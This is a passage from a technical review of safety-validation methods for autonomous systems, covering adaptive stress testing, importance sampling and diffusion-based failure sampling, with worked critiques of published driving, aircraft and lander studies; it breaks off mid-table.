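The distance term guides the solver before it has found a failure. Without it, safe episodes differ only in likelihood, and the rewards favor making no errors at all. The way distance is measured also matters. In their crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the episode. Under that rule, a car that misses a pedestrian by half a meter and drives on for 20 m gets about −30,000, while a car that stops 5 m short gets −15,000, so the near miss ranks as less promising. Using the closest distance during the episode would give the near miss −10,500 and rank it above the stop.

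A very large $\alpha$ would ensure that failures score higher than safe episodes, but it can obscure differences in likelihood while the solver is still learning. In a limited sweep of settings, Warner and colleagues found fewer but likelier failures with a small $\alpha$.

### Searching over random seeds

Lee and colleagues developed their solver for compiled software that hid its internal state. The solver could neither read that state nor restore it, so they let it choose random seeds instead. A seed is the starting number for a simulator's random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Setting the seed before each step therefore fixes the disturbance, although the simulator still draws it from the noise model. Replaying a list of seeds from the start returns the simulator to exactly the same situation, so the list can stand in for the hidden state.

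Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) organizes these lists as a tree, in which each node is a list of seeds so far and each branch adds one more. An iteration starts at the root and moves down the tree. At a node $n$ it follows the seed $z$ with the largest value of

$$Q(n,z) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(n)}{N(n,z)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average reward collected from that point on, $N(n)$ and $N(n,z)$ count visits to the node and to the branch, and $\kappa$ sets how much the search explores. The second term raises the value of branches that the search has seldom tried. On reaching a list that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it as a new node and completes the episode with random seeds, which amounts to ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. It then uses the episode's reward to update $Q$ along the path.

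A search that kept trying new seeds would never return to a promising branch, because there are so many seeds to try. The algorithm therefore adds a seed to a node only while the node has fewer than $kN^b$ seeds. In their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used $k = 0.5$, $b = 0.85$ and 2,000 iterations, which allows about 320 seeds for the first step. If the visits were spread evenly, each seed would get only about six episodes. The selection rule concentrates visits on the better branches, but much of a 50-step episode remains random. The algorithm therefore records the best complete episode separately, since it will often come from a random completion.

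Seeds suit complicated observation noise because the simulator can draw correlated drift, missed detections or rain, as long as it can also calculate the density of what it drew. But the solver can't choose a particular error, or choose to have none. If a step has six independent Gaussian noise components, one seed sets all six, and their squared sizes, measured in standard deviations, add up to about six on average. The search would have to happen on a seed that keeps the components that don't contribute to the failure small. This explains the residual sensor noise in the crosswalk results.

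### Solvers that choose the errors directly

A deep RL solver sets the size of each error itself. In the crosswalk study, a neural network produced the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the solver sampled disturbances from it. Koren and colleagues trained the network with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a deep RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the network's behavior. This kind of solver can learn to keep errors near zero when they don't help find a failure, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar states.

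However, this network needed the simulator's state as input, namely each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, call this an undesirable relaxation of the black-box assumption. They replaced the network with a recurrent one, which carries a memory from step to step and receives only the previous disturbance and the starting conditions. These inputs are enough if the solver controls all the randomness, because the starting conditions and the disturbances so far then determine the current state. One trained solver could also cover a range of starting conditions, with the car about 26 to 44 m before the crosswalk.

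The condition about randomness needs attention with deep RL policies, because many of them choose actions by sampling from a learned distribution. Unless the tester turns off the sampling or lets the solver control the seed, the same disturbance trajectory can cause a crash in one run and not in the next. A Kalman filter or a recurrent policy also has memory, which is left out if the solver receives only positions and velocities.

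| Solver | Chooses at each step | Needs, besides density, failure signal and distance |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS over seeds (Lee and colleagues) | A random seed | Control of the seed and exact replay |
| Feed-forward deep RL (Koren and colleagues) | The disturbance | The simulator's state |
| Recurrent deep RL (Koren and Kochenderfer) | The disturbance | Starting conditions and control of all randomness |
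| MCTS or deep Q-learning with a verifier (Julian and colleagues) | Strength and direction of an image change | The camera image and the controller's weights |

Later solvers follow the same division. Warner and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a deep RL algorithm that rewards some randomness in the solver's choices to keep it exploring. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* combines ship models from different suppliers. Because the models' internal states may be hidden, it uses a recurrent solver that remembers past observations. The solver steers other ships toward a vessel with a collision-avoidance system rather than corrupting that vessel's observations.

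### From aircraft to a crosswalk

Lee and colleagues introduced AST in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the fuller 2018 account, the search found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. They note that nobody can tell whether the other 82 had no reachable failure or the search missed it.

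These tests had no observation noise because the simulated sensors were perfect. The solver controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. In one failure, with a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instructed climb began from below the other aircraft. Another failure combined a fast turn with a fast descent, which Lee and colleagues judged very unlikely in operation. Its density was twelve times higher, but the two densities are not directly comparable because the failures came 36 and 48 seconds into their encounters. In some other cases, the pilot first flew against the instruction and then obeyed it. Pilots do not normally do this, so these failures are as much evidence about the pilot model as about ACAS X.

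Koren and colleagues extended the method to cars in their crosswalk study, in which the solver controlled the pedestrians as well as the sensor noise. The car approached the crosswalk at a target speed of 25 miles per hour. Its driver was a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written model that follows traffic at a safe distance. The modified model treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow and ignored anyone still on the curb. In the first two scenarios, one pedestrian started 2 m or 4 m from the center of the car's lane. In the third, two pedestrians crossed from opposite sides.

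| Scenario | MCTS: simulator steps | MCTS: score | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Both solvers found collisions in every scenario, and the deep RL solver's were more likely by the study's own score. Koren and colleagues report that the deep RL solver needed less than 1 percent of the simulator steps that MCTS did. Their figures support this in the first and third scenarios, but in the second it used 43 percent. The study also multiplied MCTS's average over 100 runs by 100, to reflect the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. A single MCTS run reached its first collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the deep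 RL solver took to train. The evidence that the deep RL solver finds more likely failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it needs fewer steps.

The study provides little evidence about observation errors, although the solver could use them. Unusual pedestrian movement affected the likelihood much more than sensor noise did, and the deep RL solver used very little noise.

### Whose fault is the crash?

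In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian turned toward the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. In the second, the pedestrian walked almost normally, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored the curb. That collision had by far the best score, which suggests that ranking failures by likelihood helps separate real defects from contrived accidents. But the search returns the most likely failure it can find in each scenario, and where the car has no comparable defect, that failure may well be a pedestrian walking into the car.

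In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden make this objection, arguing that pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions and that the study had tested only a simple rule-based driver. They instead trained an adversary to drive the car in front, limiting its speed and braking and leaving the tested policy's observations unchanged so that every collision would count against that policy. Over 50,000 episodes each, a policy trained by imitation to follow that car had 11,227 collisions, and one trained by reinforcement learning had 16.

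Their design makes it easier to tell whether the policy is to blame for a failure, but it has two limitations. The adversary's reward does not include likelihood, so all driving within the limits counts as equally plausible. The design also keeps the observations free of noise, so it cannot find the failures that noise testing looks for. A deployed policy will receive wrong readings, and if an ordinary one causes a crash, the whole system has a weakness even if the policy responded sensibly to that reading.

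One solution is to change what counts as a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that determines who responded improperly to a dangerous situation, and counted a collision only if the car had broken those rules for more than a set fraction of the episode. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common collisions. With the new reward, it behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In the example shown, sensor noise causes the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Corrupting the car's observations became worthwhile because the solver was no longer rewarded for sending a pedestrian into a car that was behaving properly.

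In their paper, the penalty for safe episodes is meant to be smaller when there is more improper driving, since such episodes are closer to a blameworthy crash, but the printed formula makes it larger. Either the sign is a misprint or the solver succeeded despite the error.

The same paper also tests a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones, to counter mode collapse, in which a search keeps returning near-copies of one failure. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary reward produced 25 failures, all caused by pedestrians. With the new reward, pedestrians caused 15 of 25, so rewarding novelty alone doesn't remove blameless failures.

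In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) applied AST to a highway driving policy trained by deep Q-learning, which addresses the complaint about rule-based drivers. The solver set the maneuvers of the eight nearest vehicles. They had no probability model for these discrete, interdependent maneuvers, so they replaced the likelihood term with a classifier trained on human judgments of which situations were dangerous. In one setup, the median share of time classified as improper under RSS rose from 21 to 32 percent. The failures became more informative about the policy, but their scores no longer measured how likely they were.

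Comparing the policy with another system can also help screen out unavoidable crashes. Lee and colleagues describe a differential version of AST that runs two simulators from the same seeds and rewards a failure of the system under test only if a baseline system avoids one. They built it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. For a driving policy, a crash that a competent baseline avoids is unlikely to be entirely the pedestrian's fault. This evidence is imperfect because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge.

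The other main response is to disturb only the sensors. Julian and colleagues tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from one camera image per second, which they had trained by supervised learning, not deep RL. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the center of the taxiway after 20 seconds. The solver searched for sequences of altered images that took the aircraft more than 10 m off center. At each step it set a limit on how much any pixel could change, and a verification program, which needs the network's weights, found the image within that limit that moved the rudder most. The noise model based likelihood only on the limit, so it treated this worst-case image as exactly as likely as harmless changes of the same maximum size.

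With two choices per step, the search found no failure when pixels could change by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028 it found a failure that took 26 steps and scored −125.8, and at 0.040 it found one that took 11 steps and scored −98.1. The shorter failure has the higher score, so it appears more likely. But these scores correspond to a standard deviation of 0.01, with pixel changes measured in units of that deviation. In plain pixel units, which the paper's formula uses as written, each step adds 4.6 nats to the score. The scores then become −6.1 and −47.5 respectively, and the longer failure appears far more likely. As with the trucking scores, the choice of unit can change the ranking of failures of different lengths.

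In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) also used only sensor disturbances. They added simulated rain to lidar recordings from 123 real driving scenes and searched for sequences that made the perception system lose track of a vehicle or badly mispredict its path. In heavy rain, their search had a failure rate of 51.2 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for random sampling. The recorded traffic never changed, so no failure could be blamed on a pedestrian. For the same reason, the test was open-loop, and a perception error could not alter the car's course and cause a collision.

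The trucking study by Warner and colleagues, which also disturbs only what the planner perceives, does run the planner in a closed loop. But it doesn't settle which collisions are the planner's fault. Of nine collisions that a second search method found, they classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because preventing those four would have required braking at more than 7 meters per second squared, which the truck could not do. This test considers only the truck's braking limit, so it doesn't show whether a planner braked too late because the perceived position was wrong by a plausible amount or because the solver used an error so large that no planner could have coped.

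## How can a search return many failures and estimate how often they occur?

AST is prone to mode collapse, so a tester often gets a list of almost identical failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, attribute this to how AST formulates the problem rather than to the choice of solver. The reward is highest for the most likely failure, so with enough training the top solutions all become minor variations of it.

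The toy lander has two equally likely ways to fail. With ten independent errors, as before, the most likely failing sequence has errors that all point the same way and grow from 0.20 m at the first step to 1.46 m at the last. Reversing the sign of every error pushes the craft off the other side of the pad, and this sequence has the same probability density. A solver that converges on leftward drift may never find the rightward failure. In a neural network, the two failures could have different causes, so retraining against leftward drift might not fix the rightward one.

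Running AST again from other starting states sometimes finds a different failure. Lipkis and Agogino consider this wasteful, because each tree search uses no information from earlier runs. The novelty rewards in the previous section produce more varied failures, but not in proportion to how often each kind would occur.

### Why a density is not a probability

AST ranks failures by probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. To get a probability, the tester also needs to know how much volume the failures fill. Lee and colleagues' score of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the aircraft failure is a density, so it does not mean the failure had a one in 190 quadrillion chance of happening. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people easily misread such numbers as evidence of exceptionally low risk.

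The difference is very large when episodes are long. Suppose a lander receives one error in its observed position and one in its observed orientation at each of 200 steps, for a total of 400 errors per episode. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, and each is measured in standard deviations, their squares add up to about 400, give or take 28, in an ordinary episode.

Suppose AST finds a failure with a squared size of only 40, by keeping most of the errors near zero. The log-density falls by half the squared size, so this failure's probability density is $e^{180}$, or about $10^{78}$, times that of an ordinary episode. Yet the lander will almost certainly never encounter it in service. Sequences with a squared size of 40 or less occupy so little volume that, despite their high density, their combined probability is below $10^{-123}$, even counting the safe ones.

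The probability of failure depends on which sequences around the one AST found also fail. In the toy lander, failure depends only on a weighted sum of the errors, so the failures fill everything beyond a flat boundary, and the most likely one lies on that boundary. Their total probability is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, which is 1.3 in ten billion. A typical failure combines the dangerous push with ordinary noise in the other 399 directions, so its squared size is about 440. If the failures instead filled only a ball of radius 1 just beyond the same sequence, AST would return that sequence with the same score, but the probability of failure would be below $10^{-400}$.

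### The failure distribution

A tester who wants typical failures, and not only the densest one, needs the failure distribution. This is the noise model restricted to the disturbance trajectories that cause failure:

$$p^{\star}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \text{ causes failure}]\;p(x)}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ causes failure}]\;p(x)\,dx.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a failing trajectory and 0 for a safe one. The constant $\mu$ is the total probability of failure under the noise model. Samples from $p^{\star}$ contain each failure pattern in proportion to how often it would occur, so the toy lander would drift left in half of the sampled failures and right in the other half.

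A method can sample failures without calculating their probability $\mu$, and vice versa. Monte Carlo sampling does both if the tester keeps the failing episodes and counts the rest, but it is too slow when failures are rare. A sampler with access to gradients through the simulator and the policy can move directly toward failures, as in the 2023 experiment on a PPO-trained pendulum policy. Black-box methods have to learn where the failures are from simulated episodes alone.

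### Sampling near the failures and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates $\mu$ by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, the proposal $q$, under which failures are common. It then gives each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for having made it more common:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ causes failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

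Consider one error $x$ from a unit Gaussian, with failure whenever it exceeds 3. The true probability is 0.00135. A tester who draws from a Gaussian centered on 3 instead of 0 gets a failure in half of the draws. The weight is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}} = e^{4.5-3x}.$$

A draw just above 3 counts as 0.011 of a failure, and a draw of 4 counts as 0.00055, because the proposal oversamples larger errors more heavily. The failures have an average weight of 0.0027. Since half of the draws fail, the estimate is half of 0.0027, or 0.00135, which is the correct failure probability.

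With 1,000 draws, the typical error of this estimate is about 6 percent. Ordinary Monte Carlo would produce one or two failures in 1,000 draws, so its estimate would have a typical error of 86 percent. It would need about 218 times as many draws to reach the same accuracy.

A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than no proposal. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance. In the example, this happens if the proposal's standard deviation falls below 0.71, because draws far above 3 become so rare that their weights grow without limit.

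Missing a failure pattern is harder to notice. Suppose errors below −3 also cause failure, so the true probability is 0.0027, but the tester still draws around +3. Only about one draw in a billion falls below −3, and each one has a weight of at least 729,000. Nearly every test will include no such draws and give an estimate of about 0.00135, half the true value, with a misleadingly small error bar. A proposal built from a collapsed search therefore tends to understate the risk.

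Long episodes also make the weights unstable, because each episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. In a Gaussian example in UBC's *Monte Carlo methods*, the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the proposal is 20 percent too wide in each dimension, each dimension multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05. Over 400 dimensions, the average squared weight grows by a factor of more than 300 million. A usable proposal for a whole episode therefore has to match the failure distribution closely.

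### Resampling around an AST failure

Lipkis and Agogino use AST's output to build the proposal for importance sampling. The ideal proposal is the failure distribution, whose peak is the most likely failure, so a proposal centered on that peak should be a reasonable start.

Let $x^*$ be the failing sequence that AST found, and suppose the noise has mean zero. At each step, the algorithm draws an error from the noise model. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it adds the AST error $x^*_t$, and otherwise it leaves the draw alone. The proposal for one step is

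$$q(x_t) = \epsilon\,p(x_t) + (1-\epsilon)\,p(x_t - x^*_t).$$

The algorithm simulates each episode and multiplies the ratios $p(x_t)/q(x_t)$ over all the steps to get the episode's weight. It then averages the weights of the episodes that fail. If an episode fails early, the algorithm keeps drawing errors up to the final step so that every weight covers the same number of steps.

The unshifted part keeps the weights bounded. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one for the same reason. Here the bound applies to each step, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ no single ratio can exceed 20, but the product over ten steps could in principle reach $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$. If the algorithm instead decided once per episode whether to apply the shift, the weight for the whole episode could not exceed 20.

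The proposal can combine several failures found by AST, but the algorithm has to pick one failing sequence for each whole episode. If it switched at every step between a sequence that pushes left and one that pushes right, the pushes would largely cancel.

Lipkis and Agogino also replace the fixed sequence with a trained deep RL solver, which they call a failure policy. Like the feed-forward solver in the crosswalk study, it chooses each disturbance from the simulator's state. It can lead to different failures from different starts, but when two failures are possible from the same start, it represents only the likelier one.

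The test case was an aircraft drifting in gusty wind toward a runway. An episode counted as a failure if the aircraft ended too far from the center line. The aircraft had no controller, and the wind moved it directly rather than adding noise to its observations. The problem is simple enough that a formula gives the exact failure probability, $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million resampled ones, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (19 percent too low), with a standard deviation of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than ten trillion episodes for similar precision.

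The true uncertainty was probably larger. As printed, the algorithm draws the aircraft's starting position from its ordinary distribution and shifts only the gusts. But about half of the failure probability comes from starts more than 0.53 units off center, which is over five standard deviations and would happen about once in 10 million episodes. A typical run therefore misses much of the failure probability, and this can't be detected from the spread of the weights it collected.

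Lipkis and Agogino say that incomplete training consistently leads to underestimates and that estimates tend to be less accurate in longer episodes. In slides on the same work, they also describe a harder test on ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones. Their failure policy controlled the pilots' commands and caused a near-collision in 97 percent of runs. They give no failure probability for that system.

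### Proposals that learn from the state

State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS), a 2024 method by Delecki and colleagues, learns the proposal without running AST first. Two small neural networks take the current state and return the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the method draws the next disturbance. The proposal therefore models one disturbance at a time instead of a whole episode, which in the F-16 case means six numbers instead of 1,200.

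Training minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the failure distribution and the proposal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\star}\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^{\star}}\!\left[\log\frac{p^{\star}(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

This becomes very large if the proposal almost never produces some kind of failure that does occur, so it favors proposals that cover every failure pattern over those that concentrate on one.

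The difficulty is that the formula averages over failures, which the method doesn't yet have. SPAIS handles this by maintaining a set of episodes and improving it in rounds:

1. The current proposal generates a new episode for each one in the set.
2. Each new episode gets a weight, its density under the noise model divided by its density under the proposal. To let the search make progress before it finds any failures, SPAIS multiplies this by a smooth score that is near 1 for failures and falls toward 0 for safe episodes.
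3. The new episode replaces the old one with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w'$ and $w$ are the new and old weights. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to make a set of samples gradually follow a target distribution.
4. The method refits the proposal to the updated set.

The final estimate uses all the episodes from every round, and for this it counts only true failures.

Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with plain Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM also refits a proposal in rounds, moving toward rarer and more dangerous outcomes, but it typically uses a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of a few Gaussians. In this comparison, its proposal did not depend on the state. Each method had 50,000 simulations per trial. The table gives the average size of the error relative to a reference value.

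| System under test | What the search disturbed | Monte Carlo | CEM | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a rule-based controller | Torque | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk, hand-written driving model | Pedestrian's movement and the car's measurements of it | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Other aircraft's vertical speed | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Observed orientation and angular velocity | 74% | 113% | 9% |

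The pendulum can fall left or right, but as in the one-sided example above, CEM learned to push only one way, and it underestimated the failure probability by about half. SPAIS learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found both kinds of fall. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also reports that CEM estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions.

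SPAIS's smallest errors are about as small as the experiment could detect. The pendulum's reference value comes from 10 million random simulations that contained about 196 failures, so it is uncertain by about 7 percent.

Like Lipkis and Agogino's algorithm, SPAIS draws the starting state from its ordinary distribution. The other aircraft's starting state varied in the collision avoidance test, which may partly explain that test's larger error. Of the four tests, only the F-16 one disturbed observations alone, and none tested a deep RL policy.

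Researchers have applied importance sampling to policies trained by reinforcement learning, but with disturbances other than observation noise. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. A neural network scored how risky each of 10,000 candidate pieces of terrain was for the robot, and the sampler favored the risky ones while giving every piece some chance of being selected. They used the samples mainly to train a better policy. They also warn that multiplying many per-step ratios can produce very large weights.

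### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A Gaussian proposal, even one that changes with the state, can represent only failure distributions with simple shapes. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DiFS. It instead trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce whole disturbance trajectories.

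A diffusion model learns by destroying examples and then restoring them. Starting from a disturbance trajectory $x_0$, the training procedure mixes in a little random noise at each of $K$ stages,

$$x_k \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;x_{k-1},\; \beta_k I\right),$$

where $\beta_k$ sets how much, until almost nothing of the original remains. (This is a training device, separate from the sensor noise under study.) The network learns to reverse one stage at a time. After training, it can turn pure random noise into a new disturbance trajectory. DiFS also gives the network a desired distance to failure, so the tester can ask for trajectories that end in a crash or come close to one.

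At first there are no crashes to learn from, so DiFS approaches them in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of disturbance trajectories from the noise model, typically 10,000, simulate each one and record how near it came to failure.
2. Set a threshold at a chosen quantile of these distances. In most of the tests this was the median, so half of the batch falls below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on the trajectories and their distances.
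4. Ask the model for new trajectories, with desired distances spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
5. Simulate the new trajectories, record their actual distances, and add them to the data.
6. Lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new distances, and retrain on the stored trajectories from the dangerous end of the data.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the threshold reaches the failure event.

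When the loop ends with the median as the quantile, at least half of the last batch has failed.

Asking the network for a particular distance speeds up the search. In the lander test below, about one episode in two million fails. A method that kept only the more dangerous half of the possibilities in each round would need about 21 rounds to reach those failures, but the budget of 100,000 simulations allowed ten. DiFS can use fewer rounds because the network generalizes from the distances it has seen to smaller ones. In a two-dimensional test problem, removing the distance input increased the number of rounds from four to eight.

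DiFS gives up likelihood weighting for this speed. AST includes the density of every disturbance in its reward, and SPAIS includes it in every weight, but DiFS never calculates a density. It uses the noise model only in the first batch, and later rounds train on trajectories generated by its own network. If the network overproduces one kind of failure, the algorithm has no weights to correct this. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the samples follow the failure distribution.

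### How closely DiFS matched the true failures

To check this, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures from each failure distribution by Monte Carlo sampling. They then measured coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure at least as close as their fifth-nearest other true failure. Even a second set of 1,000 true failures would have a coverage of only about 0.97. Their density metric, which is unrelated to probability density, is higher when generated failures land where true ones are common.

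The lander was the most demanding case. It was flown by a hand-written controller instead of a deep RL policy. The search added noise to the lander's observed horizontal position and orientation at each of 200 steps, as in the 400-number example. Landing outside the pad counted as a failure. The reference failure rate was 5.6 in ten million, estimated from two billion Monte Carlo simulations that took 520 days of computing time.

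That rate depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. Each position error had a standard deviation of about 0.56, and the pad extended 0.25 to either side of its center. If both use the same units, about two thirds of the position readings were off by more than half the width of the pad. But the lander almost always landed safely because independent errors largely cancel, as in the toy lander. Persistent errors of the same size would probably cause far more failures.

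With 100,000 training simulations, more than 66 percent of DiFS samples were failures on both the lander and the F-16. DiFS also covered the true failures better than AST and CEM on all five test problems. AST also found failures in a large share of its lander runs, but those failures were close to one another. The pendulum and the lander can each fail to the left or the right. AST and CEM both had coverage below 0.5 on these two problems, even though the CEM proposal had two Gaussian components and could in principle have covered both sides.

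This comparison is somewhat unfair to AST, which searches for the single likeliest failure rather than the full range. Testers shouldn't treat a set of AST failures as a representative sample, but the low coverage doesn't mean AST performed badly at its intended task. The same trade-off appeared on the commercial trucking planner. Warner and colleagues report that AST caused collisions in 94.6 percent of runs but kept repeating one pattern. Only 3.1 percent of DiFS runs collided, but the errors were likelier and more varied.

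None of the DiFS test systems was a deep RL policy. The other three robotics problems were a pendulum disturbed by torque, a rule-based car at an intersection with errors in its view of another car, and a version of the F-16 case.

DiFS samples failures, but Delecki and colleagues did not use it to estimate $\mu$; all the failure probabilities in their paper come from Monte Carlo. An importance sampling estimate would need the density $q(x)$ of each generated trajectory. A diffusion model does not provide this density directly, although they mention that diffusion models have the potential to compute likelihoods.

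### A 21 percent collision rate that is not a risk

A reader could easily confuse a sampler's success rate with a failure probability in a driving study by Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025). *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extended the diffusion approach to varying starting positions and speeds. A simulated car had to cross a four-way intersection while a second car arrived from one of the roads. The Intelligent Driver Model, the hand-written model from the crosswalk study, controlled the speed of both cars. The search corrupted the first car's observations of the second car's relative position and velocity at 23 time steps.

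Wang and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model for each road the second car could come from. The tested car always came from the south.

| Second car comes from | Collisions per million random simulations | Diffusion samples that collide | CEM samples that collide | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | none found |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
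| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

In one scenario, 21.34 percent of the error sequences generated by a network trained to cause collisions did cause one. This figure measures how efficiently the search uses simulation time. Under the study's own noise model, the collision rate in that scenario was 1.45 in a million, about 147,000 times lower. The scenario with the fewest collisions under random noise had the most successful sampler, so the sampler's success rate doesn't indicate how common collisions are.

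In the other three scenarios, the gain over random sampling ranged from 6-fold to about 430-fold. The success rate was limited partly because the network chose only the observation errors. The second car's behavior and the first car's destination varied at random, so the same errors could cause a collision in one run and not in the next.

The Monte Carlo rate also doesn't estimate how often a real car would crash, because Wang and colleagues chose the noise level "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", not to match a sensor. They give its variance as 1/0.15, a standard deviation of about 2.6. A lane in the simulator is 0.04 units wide, and the car starts at most 0.65 units from the intersection. If the noise uses the same units, a typical position error is about 65 lane widths, and the car can learn almost nothing about the other vehicle's position from a single reading. The study is still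 good evidence that a diffusion model can find rare collisions more efficiently than CEM in most of these scenarios, and can represent them better.

A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), reports training one diffusion model to cover all four roads. Collisions with cars from the north were far more frequent and soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the failures involving other roads. This resembles mode collapse, though an accurate sampler would also produce few of the rarer failures. If the second car is equally likely to come from each road, Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo rates imply that about 87 percent of collisions involve a car from the north and only one in 600 a car from the south. An accurate sampler would therefore rarely include the southern case, even though its cause might need a separate fix. The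 follow-up went back to one model per road, which gives each scenario its own set of failures but does not show how common each set is.

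## How are failure traces turned into a diagnosed pattern?

A search produces a list of error sequences. To repair the system, an engineer needs to know what the sequences have in common, when the errors mattered and whether a better response would have avoided the crash. The trucking study by Warner and colleagues addresses most of these questions. Its planner is not an RL policy, since it selects paths by rules and refines them by numerical optimization, so the study is evidence about the method of diagnosis and not about how deep RL policies fail.

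In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway while the search adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1 percent of random simulations, while the commercial planner crashed in none.

| Method | Evaluation episodes | Collisions | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
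| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

By the 3/n rule, 2,000 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15 percent. AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 episodes before this evaluation. DiFS probably stopped too early. It kept the most dangerous 30 percent of each batch, so if its threshold had reached the failure event, at least 30 percent of the last batch would have ended in a collision.

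### Did AST find the most likely failure?

AST's collisions scored 1,379 nats lower on average than DiFS's, even though AST rewards likelihood at every step and DiFS never calculates it. Episode length could explain some of this gap, since the score adds up log-densities until the collision. With the other vehicle 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side, each step of ordinary noise contributes about −2 nats. For length alone to explain the gap, AST's collisions would have to come almost 700 steps later than DiFS's, in episodes nearly twice as long.

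If AST had found the most likely failure, it should have scored higher than DiFS. A typical failure contains ordinary noise that the most likely failure mostly avoids, and with two error components this noise lowers the score by about 1 nat per step. If DiFS's errors were of ordinary size, its average score implies episodes of roughly 700 steps, so the most likely failure should score about 700 nats above a typical one. AST's average was instead about 1,400 nats below DiFS's. AST could still have found a few likely failures despite its low average, but Warner and colleagues also report that DiFS consistently found the likeliest individual failures.

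The size of the penalty for a safe episode offers a partial explanation. Warner and colleagues trained AST for 300 episodes at each of four values of the fixed penalty $\alpha$:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Collisions | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
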